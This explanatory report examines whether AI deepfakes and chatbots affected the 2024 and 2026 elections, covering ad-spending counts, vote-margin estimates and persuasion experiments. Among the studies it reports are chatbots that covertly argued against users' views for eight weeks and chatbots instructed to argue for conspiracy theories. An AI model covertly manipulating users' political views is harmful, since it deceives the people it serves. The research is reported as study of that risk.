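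Gaps in the lists matter less for widely seen deepfakes than for local ones. A deepfake that deceived millions of voters in a national race would have reached many people who wanted to expose it, including the victim's campaign. It is unlikely that every list-maker missed one, so the finding that no such fake appeared in 2024 is fairly secure. The lists are much weaker evidence about a sheriff's race in a county without a newspaper. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a note that the low totals could mean either a small threat or many missing entries. They lean towards a small threat because independent lists gave similar totals, but that agreement is less reassuring if the lists share sources.

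Brennen and colleagues want Meta and Google to add one column to their ad data showing whether the advertiser used AI. They suggest that states regulating AI could require it. Few states have made measurement a purpose of their deepfake laws, and labels that only viewers can see are of almost no use to researchers.

### The 2026 midterms

Paid advertising is easier to track than social media posts because somebody has to buy the airtime. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, monitors US political ads, and in 2026 it began publishing counts of those that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gave the first count in May, and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gave the next in early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on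 AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the October figures.

| Date of count | AI-assisted ads | Spending | Ads from Republican side | Ads from Democratic side | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
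| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

Independent candidates and groups without a clear party bought the rest. According to Deck, the total had reached $187 million by mid-November, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Wesleyan had put the 2024 figure at less than $50,000.

Some of this growth reflects a more thorough search. In May the project relied on news reports, disclaimers and a watch for obvious deepfakes, and its own coders had only just started. By September the coders were also flagging ads with AI visuals of any kind, so they would have found more ads even if campaigns had made no new ones. The 2024 figure is probably the least reliable, because the project described its May analysis as new and may have looked less closely two years earlier. Even if the true 2024 figure were 100 times higher, at $5 million, spending would still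 have grown 37-fold. The ads' dates are also direct evidence of a real surge, since 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared after the beginning of April.

In a survey by the political consultants' association, 83 percent of professionals said they used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59 percent the year before. Much of that use is drafting scripts and fundraising emails, where voters would never notice the AI.

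The $187 million is mostly the cost of showing ads. Wesleyan's figures are estimates by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact of what sponsors paid to run each ad. Sponsors spent about $620,000 on the average AI-assisted ad in the October count. Between September and October, the number of ads rose by a third and spending rose by about 70 percent, partly because sponsors kept paying to run ads already on the list. One expensive ad in a large state can add more to the total than a dozen cheap ones.

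AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. In late May, the identified ads accounted for about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races. Total political ad spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The early September total for identified AI ads was less than 3 percent of that amount, and overall spending had grown by then. These figures miss some AI ads, so the real share was higher, perhaps much higher if every ad with an AI-retouched background counts.

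The partisan gap has several possible causes. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads because party leaders, especially Trump, have supported the industry. Republicans told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that the ads were cheaper and easier to make than conventional commercials, but that would be equally true for Democrats, so cost and ease alone cannot explain the gap.

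The rising share of ads without a disclaimer is hard to interpret because one of the ways Wesleyan finds AI ads is to search for disclaimers, which turns up only labelled ads. While the project depended heavily on this method, labelled ads were bound to be over-represented. As coders began to spot unlabelled ads, the labelled share would have fallen from 48 percent even if campaigns had not changed their behaviour. The true share without a disclaimer in October was probably above 73 percent, since unlabelled ads are the most likely to be missed. A missing label also does not show that a sponsor broke the law, because the ads ran in 34 states, only about 30 states required any disclaimer, and many of those laws apply only to deceptive material or only near an election.

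### Open use and deception

The Wesleyan totals cover every use of AI, which Rogelberg notes can range from a generated handshake used in place of stock footage to a candidate's likeness. The closest thing to a breakdown by type comes from the Purdue database. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject.

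Realistic and damaging fakes, which are what most people think of as deepfakes, made up 11.6 percent, or about eight cases. Another 10.1 percent were realistic and flattering, such as a candidate giving a fine speech that never took place. The other 78.3 percent were plainly unreal. Most of those were flattering, like the images that used P'Nut, a pet squirrel put down by the authorities, to promote Trump. The rest mocked an opponent, for instance by showing a candidate as a film villain. Fakes made with newer tools were no more likely to be realistic attacks than those made with traditional editing techniques.

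This seems to clash with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of their cases were deceptive. The difference is partly geographic, because one sample covers a single American race and the other covers the whole world. It also comes from definitions, because Wack and colleagues classify fakes by how they look, while Kapoor and Narayanan judged the intent behind them. A crude image can still come from someone who hopes to fool people. Eight cases out of about 70 is also a small number to generalise from.

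Campaigns have reasons to keep their use of AI obvious. Operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real, and that an ad that tries to trick them may make its sponsor look dishonest. A cartoonish ad is less likely to do so, although voters may dismiss it as "AI slop". According to Michigan Public, the most visible use of AI in many countries in 2024 was in memes and other content whose makers did not hide that they had used AI, and politicians often shared it openly. Jokes can also spread without being believed. Most of these reasons apply to campaigns with a reputation to protect, and none would restrain anonymous accounts from trying to deceive voters.

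The 2026 ads blur the line between caricature and deception. James Talarico, the Democrat in the Texas Senate race, became one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). An ad by a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The ad drew millions of online views (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*), though probably few viewers thought the performance was real. An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The crayon marks the ad as caricature, but a viewer could easily think Talarico had said the words. Talarico called such ads lies.

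Other sponsors made ads closer to the fakes that people had feared. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Democratic senator Jon Ossoff voicing support for something he had not endorsed on camera. Wack and colleagues cite a realistic attack by Andrew Cuomo's team on Zohran Mamdani in the race for mayor of New York. In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Wesleyan's researchers describe that ad as one of the easy ones to catch.

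These videos also weaken the claim that anyone could make such fakes cheaply without AI. In 2024, a few hundred dollars was enough to hire a voice actor or have a photograph doctored, but not to make a convincing film of a Senate candidate singing in costume, which would have needed a lookalike, a studio and a visual effects team. A campaign that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on showing an ad might be able to afford that, but a small group posting videos for free could not. AI therefore probably adds more to what small groups can do than to what campaigns can.

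### Wrong or early

People who warned about election deepfakes in 2024 can cite the 2026 figures to argue that they were only two years early. They have a good case on volume, because AI has since become routine in political advertising.

The best-known warnings were instead about floods of fakes from foreign governments and anonymous tricksters, arriving too late for anyone to correct. Wesleyan counted paid ads, most of them from candidates, parties and political groups that wanted voters to see them for weeks. Its count therefore can't show whether anonymous fakes also multiplied, and the $187 million figure doesn't measure them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a forecast that fits 2026 better. He told Michigan Public that, going into 2024, he worried more about a "death by a thousand cuts" than a single AI bombshell.

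People have also long made such warnings prematurely. OpenAI initially held back its most capable GPT-2 language models in 2019, partly for fear that people would use them to produce misinformation. Similar warnings came before the 2020 US election, after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and when AI photo editing reached smartphones in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan trace the worry back to photo retouching and to a 1912 bill, which died in the Senate, that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. If people repeat a forecast at every release, it will eventually coincide with a real increase, which is only weak evidence that they understood the cause.

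The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan did not think that better technology would make AI disinformation more effective, and they expected distribution to remain the bottleneck. The 2026 spending supports them on distribution, because campaigns still had to pay heavily to put their AI ads in front of voters. But they built their argument on the 39 deceptive cases of 2024, most of them cheap to imitate, and could not have foreseen from those how quickly established campaigns would adopt the tools, or that a Senate candidate would release a realistic fake of his opponent under his own name.

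## Whether AI content changed votes or trust

Measuring an ad's effect on votes is harder than counting ads, because researchers must estimate how the people who saw it would have voted otherwise, and ballots are secret. They therefore compare people who saw the ad with people who did not, ideally assigned at random, and the groups must be very large because the effects are small. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which chance alone could explain. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size. With 3,000 people in each group, the shift would have to be about 3.6 points to have the same chance of being detected.

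Yet if 0.7 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 1.4 points, which can decide a close race. Effects too small for most experiments to detect can therefore still matter. Researchers need fewer participants if they survey the same people before and after trying to persuade them, as most experiments on AI persuasion do, but these surveys measure opinions rather than votes.

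### What the robocall could have done

Nobody knows how many people the fake Biden call kept at home before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, but the call and vote counts limit how large its effect could have been. The calling company recorded 9,581 calls. Biden won about 79,000 write-in votes and the runner-up, Dean Phillips, about 24,000, a margin of roughly 55,000. The percentages in the first two columns below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

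| Scenario | Calls that someone heard | Hearers who stayed home because of the call | Votes lost | Share of the winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.02% |
| Middle | 30% | 5% | 144 | 0.3% |
| High | 60% | 20% | 1,150 | 2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 9,581 | 17% |

Even if every call had reached two voters and kept both at home, Biden would have won easily. Under the middle assumptions, erasing his margin would have taken about 3.7 million calls, in a state of about 1.4 million people. The calls may also have gained him votes on balance, because some Democrats may have voted out of anger at the trick.

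Whether a fake changes an election result also depends on the margin, however. A loss of 144 votes is trivial in a statewide primary, but it would reverse the result in a state legislative race decided by 100. Kramer's calls cost little, so somebody could repeat them in a small race, where fewer journalists would be around to expose them.

### Slovakia and Romania

People who believe AI has already swung an election usually cite Slovakia. In September 2023, the fake audio clip imitated the leader of Progressive Slovakia, which won about 18 percent of the vote. Smer, led by Robert Fico, won about 23 percent, a lead of about 148,000 votes out of nearly three million. To cost Progressive Slovakia first place by keeping its supporters at home, the clip would have had to deter more than a fifth of them, in an election with unusually high turnout. If it had instead moved people directly to Smer,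 about 74,000 switches would have been enough.

Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, and the surprise of the final count made the clip look more important. But exit polls interview people who have already voted, so anyone the clip had persuaded would have reported their changed vote, and the clip cannot explain why the polls and the count differed. Progressive Slovakia might not have governed even if it had finished first, because Fico formed a majority with two other parties that could have governed with him from second place. AI was central to the clip, since the speaker's voice was synthetic, but the case that the clip decided the election is weak. It may still have moved some thousands of votes, but nobody can now find out.

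In Romania the role of AI is harder to identify. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had recently polled in single digits, came first in the first round of the presidential election with about 23 percent. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used about 25,000 accounts, which became highly active in the final two weeks, and influencers who did not disclose that they were being paid. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

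The court mentioned AI in a phrase about the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, alongside undeclared funding. It did not identify a decisive deepfake or estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. The documents mostly described concealed money and coordinated accounts, helped by a recommendation algorithm. A law requiring labels on deepfakes would have affected little of this.

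Georgescu would have missed the run-off if he had lost about 350,000 of his 2.1 million votes. He ran almost no conventional campaign and plainly owed a good deal to TikTok, so a loss of that size is plausible. But he also drew on real discontent. When Romania held the election again in May 2025, without Georgescu, the nationalist George Simion won about 41 percent in the first round before losing the run-off. Romania is the strongest recent case for worrying about manipulated elections, though it gives little reason to worry about deepfakes in particular. The judges' response was also far more drastic than any American state law, and they acted without a measurement of the harm.

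### The case that mass persuasion is hard

No one has confirmed that AI decided any of these elections, as Simon and Altay would have predicted. They argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that campaigners who use AI still face all the difficulties they faced before, but there is a serious objection to each step of their argument.

One reason to doubt that AI content changed many votes is that people often form an attachment to a party early in life and judge later information through it, so they seldom consider a new message with an open mind. This pattern is well established for general elections in countries with stable parties. The objection is that close elections depend on people without firm loyalties, and that party labels offer little guidance in primaries, nonpartisan local contests or countries like Romania, where an independent candidate could gain wide support within weeks.

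Changing how many political ads people saw had little effect in two experiments. In one, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found minimal effects, although turnout shifted slightly. In the other, researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, on how much people liked the candidates, or on whether they thought the election legitimate. Repetition does not always persuade people, since repeated false statements by Donald Trump increased belief among Republicans but reduced it among Democrats.

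These experiments show the effect of one more ad in a contest already full of ads for both sides. A deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime would work differently, because viewers would take it as news. Simon and Altay point out that people quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died and that Russia had invaded Ukraine because they trusted the sources. A fake that seemed to come from a trusted source could be believed for the same reason. Simon and Altay reply that trusted outlets have reputations to protect and would be ruined if they used AI to mislead. That is a good answer when reporters have a week to check a clip, but a much weaker one the night before a vote.

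A third step in the argument is that people are not gullible. A combined analysis of studies from 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, found that people distinguish true news from false quite well and tend to err by doubting true stories. But they may not do as well in a fluent conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people who had argued with an AI or a human whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

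Simon and Altay mainly stress how hard it is to get a fake seen, which Kapoor and Narayanan also see as the bottleneck. Campaigns can pay for an audience, though, and chatbots do not have to compete for attention because their users start the conversation. In a 2024 survey of several countries, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information. Chatbots have since spread to hundreds of millions of weekly users, some of whom discuss politics with them.

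Finally, they argued in 2025 that AI was not clearly more persuasive than the best existing messages and that it seemed to persuade mainly by supplying facts, which would favour true positions. Newer experiments have found evidence against both claims. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The chatbots raised belief as readily as they lowered it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards.

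The researchers also found that telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for conspiracies, that later corrections reversed the effect, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracies. So developers can do something about the problem, if the person running the model wants them to.

Simon has since revised part of the argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he accepts that AI can persuade and bases his case on how hard it is to get people's attention and make a changed view last.

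### Whether a deepfake is more convincing than a headline

The alarm of 2024 rested on the assumption that realistic video deceives people in a way that words do not. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger had tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, first circulated in 2021. They presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans in different formats, including deepfake video, audio and a written headline. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake credible, but it was no more credible than the same scandal in text or audio. It also did no more damage to their opinion of Warren than the other formats did.

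This result supports the sceptics' view of the term subtracted in the harm formula, the damage that cheap fakes would have done anyway. If a false headline deceives as many people as a false video, banning the video removes little of the danger. The experiment's main weakness is its age, because the tools of 2020 left flaws that later ones do not. It also compared single exposures, whereas online a video may spread further than a headline because people enjoy it more. A cheap fake cut from real footage also has an advantage, because the face and voice are genuine.

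Conversation seems to be the format that matters most for ordinary persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared a chatbot's written message with a live exchange on the same British political issues. The exchange changed opinions by 41 to 52 percent more, depending on the model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Simon notes that in this research, personalising answers to a user's attitudes and demographics had little effect, but filling them with facts had a substantial one. The weak effect of personalisation counts against another popular fear, that AI would win elections by tailoring a message to every voter's psychology.

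### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could out-persuade people who are good at persuasion and have strong reasons to try. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and then rated the statement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

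The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn a £1,000 prize. The researchers also recruited the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 members of the public, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

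| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place, but their scores did not improve by a statistically significant amount. No human persuader beat the AI's average by a statistically significant margin.

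The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from its speed, and it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

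The AI's advantage extended to donations. In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A lasting effect of 1.9 points is still large for a single 14-minute conversation. But using the technique in an election would require holding the conversation close to polling day, with voters who had agreed to it. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters will spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

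Opinions on a policy are also easier to move than a choice of candidate. In a study described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, over 2,300 Americans rated their support for Trump or Harris out of 100 in late summer 2024, then talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him. That is a large effect compared with political advertising, but a voter whose support for Trump rises from 5 to 9 still votes for Harris. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions, such as signing petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite it, say the effects on the two can be uncorrelated, so the chatbot that is best at changing minds may not be best at getting people to act.

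### Eight weeks of covert argument

An everyday chatbot that quietly favours one side is a more realistic threat than a debate that voters have agreed to join. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used the chatbot, which covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

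After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation had moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a ratio of about ten to one, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers asked the question. The covert effect was small by either measure. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

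The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, so those who seldom talked about economic policy saw few of its arguments. Most people would encounter such a chatbot in the same way. But the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, and a company that controls a popular assistant could influence many topics for years. If a third of voters used an assistant that raised one candidate's share of their votes by one percentage point, that candidate's national share would rise by a third of a point. The gap between two candidates would change by two thirds of a point, which would matter only in a very close election. It is unknown whether the shift would grow over several years or level off.

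These experiments bear on whether the 2024 alarm had the right target. Public warnings concentrated on deceptive likenesses, and legislators wrote laws about depictions of people. The strongest effect that researchers have measured comes from a machine that presents arguments in conversation and depicts nobody. Most deepfake laws would not apply to it. Nor would extending their favourite remedy help much, to judge by an experiment with over 1,500 Americans that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. Messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 points, and telling readers that AI had written them made no difference, even though most readers believed the label. (A label on a fake video has a different job, which is to tell viewers that the event did not happen.)

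The evidence does not clearly show, however, that legislators should have feared chatbots instead. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can obtain the technology. Some persuasion may go unseen, since nobody outside a campaign can read its private messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns in the midterms experimented with AI texting, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

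Lower cost is a more modest reason for campaigns to try chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both getting a message to voters and getting them to accept it. Simon reports their figures as $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, against $100 for traditional methods. But both figures assume that campaigns do persuade people, which is hard to reconcile with the field experiments that found an average effect of zero.

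### What the midterms can tell us about AI ads

The 2026 midterms were a much larger test of AI advertising than 2024. In November, NPR ran Javaid's article under a headline saying that AI-generated political ads "didn't sway voters". The most obvious evidence is that Republican-affiliated groups ran most of the AI ads, as Deck reported, and the Republicans lost.

That result does not show what effect the ads had. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans would have expected losses even without AI ads. Campaigns also tend to spend heavily where they are in trouble, so ads and defeats appear together even when the ads help. If ads cut a candidate's losing margin from six points to five, they helped, but the loss makes them look like a failure. If the Republicans had won, many commentators would probably have credited the ads, on equally poor evidence.

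Whether the ads swayed voters is also two questions: whether an AI ad moves more votes than no ad, and whether it moves more than the filmed ad the campaign would otherwise have made. Even if an AI ad is no more persuasive than a filmed one, the campaign may gain by spending the money it saves on production on more airtime. A sponsor could separate these effects by showing an AI version and a filmed version of the same script in randomly chosen markets and neither version in others. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral and social impact was yet to be seen, and it was still unknown after the votes were counted.

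Even so, NPR was probably right that the effect was small. AI ads were a small share of advertising, most were familiar kinds of political ads, and such ads seldom move many votes in general elections. This reasoning depends on decades of earlier experiments and would have been just as sound if the Republicans had won. It applies less well to an invented speech that viewers thought was real, because no one has measured how many people believed the fake monologues of candidates such as Talarico.

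### The liar's dividend and trust

An election can suffer without any votes changing if people stop believing genuine evidence. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. The Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, recounted that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. People who believed Trump cited the lack of a reflection of the crowd on the side of Harris's plane, but the plane was angled away from the crowd. His claim relied on the same suspicion as the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence against themselves as fake, although this photograph was not evidence against him.

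The liar's dividend itself has experimental support. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, apologised or said nothing. The false denial won more support than an apology or silence, and it worked among voters of different parties, according to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary for the research network EGAP.

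The denials worked against written reports and largely failed against video. Politicians could already gain by denying a newspaper story without AI, which limits how much of the dividend anyone can attribute to deepfakes. But Schiff and colleagues published their results before convincing AI video was widely available, when a recording still seemed close to proof. If viewers now think anyone could have faked a video, denials that used to fail may start to succeed. Repeating the experiments with current audiences would be a cheap way to find out.

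In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. They found that viewers were more likely to feel uncertain about it than to be fooled, and that the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Some of that distrust may be healthy, since social media carries plenty of false news, but it becomes harmful when people apply it selectively. In a second experiment, Barari, Lucas and Munger asked people to separate real political videos from deepfakes, and partisans were more likely to dismiss a genuine clip as fake when it embarrassed their own side.

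## Why voters and legislators backed restrictions

Many Americans expected AI to damage the 2024 campaign before they knew much about the technology. In late 2023, nearly six in ten adults told pollsters that AI tools would increase the spread of false information in the coming election, and 6 percent expected a decrease, according to Augusta Free Press' *Majority of Americans concerned about AI spreading false information*. Only 46 percent had heard or read at least some about such tools, so at least one adult in ten expected an increase after hearing or reading little or nothing about them.

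Concern was still high the following summer. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports on a survey of 9,720 adults between 26 August and 2 September 2024. Asked how people would use AI during the presidential campaign, 39 percent said mostly for bad purposes, 5 percent mostly for good ones and 27 percent about equally for both. Fifty-seven percent were extremely or very concerned that someone would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about the candidates. According to Fox Business' *Most Americans expect AI abuses to impact 2024 election*, 70 percent of respondents to an Elon University poll thought AI-made falsehoods, including deepfakes, were likely to affect the election, though researchers later found little sign that they had.

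British opinion was similar. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports a survey taken about a month before that year's general election. Nine in ten respondents were concerned about deepfakes, but only about 6 percent remembered seeing any of a selection of well-known political ones. Eight percent had made a deepfake.

The reassuring studies of 2024 do not seem to have changed many minds. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85 percent of 1,591 adults thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the midterms. This doesn't show that concern rose from 57 to 85 percent, because Pew asked people how worried they were and Marist asked only whether something would happen. Some AI content was bound to mislead somebody, so a respondent who thought the problem trivial could still have answered "very likely". When Marist asked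 for the biggest threat to safe elections, only 26 percent named misleading information of any kind, down from 35 percent in January 2020, before generative AI was widely available.

General unease about AI is also widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 and 2 percent in February. Neither question mentioned elections. Eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so many may have been thinking of jobs rather than deepfakes.

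### Fear for other people

People can worry about fakes without expecting to be fooled themselves, because they tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are. This is called the third-person effect. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, studied what predicts fear of misinformation, using surveys of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States. The strongest predictor was the belief that others, especially strangers rather than family and friends, were more vulnerable than oneself. People who worried more were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation, which keeps a cascade going.

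The belief that other people are easier to fool makes restrictions attractive. Someone who is sure they can spot any deepfake loses little if the state bans deepfakes, and expects the ban to protect everybody else. At most half of people can be harder to fool than the typical person, but most people may still be right that some others are more gullible than they are. This would be true if a small minority fell for most fakes.

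The link from this belief to support for deepfake laws is plausible but less well documented. *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an American study by Chung and colleagues in which participants expected to gain more from ChatGPT than other people would, and to use it more critically and ethically. According to the study's title, such gaps between how people judge themselves and others predicted their attitudes to regulating ChatGPT. The same probably holds for rules on deepfakes, but using a chatbot is different from being targeted by a deepfake.

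### What alarming articles do to readers

Simon and Altay also cite a survey by Yan and colleagues in which four out of five respondents worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more AI news worried more. Such a survey can't show whether the news caused the worry or worried people sought out the news.

In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) tested how alarming coverage of disinformation in general affects readers. In May 2022, they randomly assigned 596 Americans to read an alarming article, 590 to read a balanced one, and 604 to read nothing. Both articles cited the same studies on the dangers of false news, but the balanced one added research showing that false news reaches few people and has limited effects. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much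 each group of readers differed from the people who read nothing.

| Outcome | After the alarming article | After the balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing made-up news as a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Accepting election results even if the winner used false claims | −0.10 | +0.08 |

Only four of these differences are statistically significant: the two in the first row, and the alarming article's effects on support for restrictions and on satisfaction. The last two only just pass the usual threshold in a study that tested several outcomes, so we should not rely on them heavily. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the effects small but expect them to add up because people read many such warnings. The effects could also level off, since people who had read no article already rated the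 problem at 5.6 out of 7, which leaves little room for that rating to rise.

The balanced article lowered fear almost five times as much as the alarming one raised it, yet it left support for restrictions unchanged. If support changed in proportion to fear, the balanced article should have reduced support by about 0.9 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that frightening people creates demand for regulation more easily than reassuring them removes it. That would help explain why legislators kept passing deepfake laws after the 2024 studies. It also implies that something besides the current level of fear sustains support.

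The effect on satisfaction with democracy may not hold elsewhere. In *Too Much Alarmism*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarming, balanced and reassuring messages about misinformation on about 2,300 people in each of two countries, Austria and the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, alarming messages made people see a greater threat to democracy and increased polarisation, but no message changed how satisfied people were with democracy.

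Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran a similar test about AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). In April 2024, they first asked 1,199 Americans about specific uses of AI in campaigns. Deepfakes that attack an opponent worried 72 percent of those shown that example, and 68 percent thought such deepfakes broke campaign norms. Fake social media accounts run with AI, which most deepfake laws do not cover, worried 76 percent. Even using AI to write emails and speeches worried 63 percent.

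In June, researchers ran an experiment with 1,985 people. Some read short descriptions of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, others read about more ordinary uses, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 29 percent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. With roughly 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points. Readers of the deception text also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections, but they did not think elections were significantly less fair.

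Halting all AI development is an extreme response to dishonest campaign ads, and survey respondents can endorse it without facing any consequences. The third study in the same paper offers a better reason for wanting a law. Among 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, reading that a party's candidates had used AI deceptively did not lower people's opinion of that party, whichever party it was. If voters won't punish a campaign for deceiving them, the law may be the only way to penalize it.

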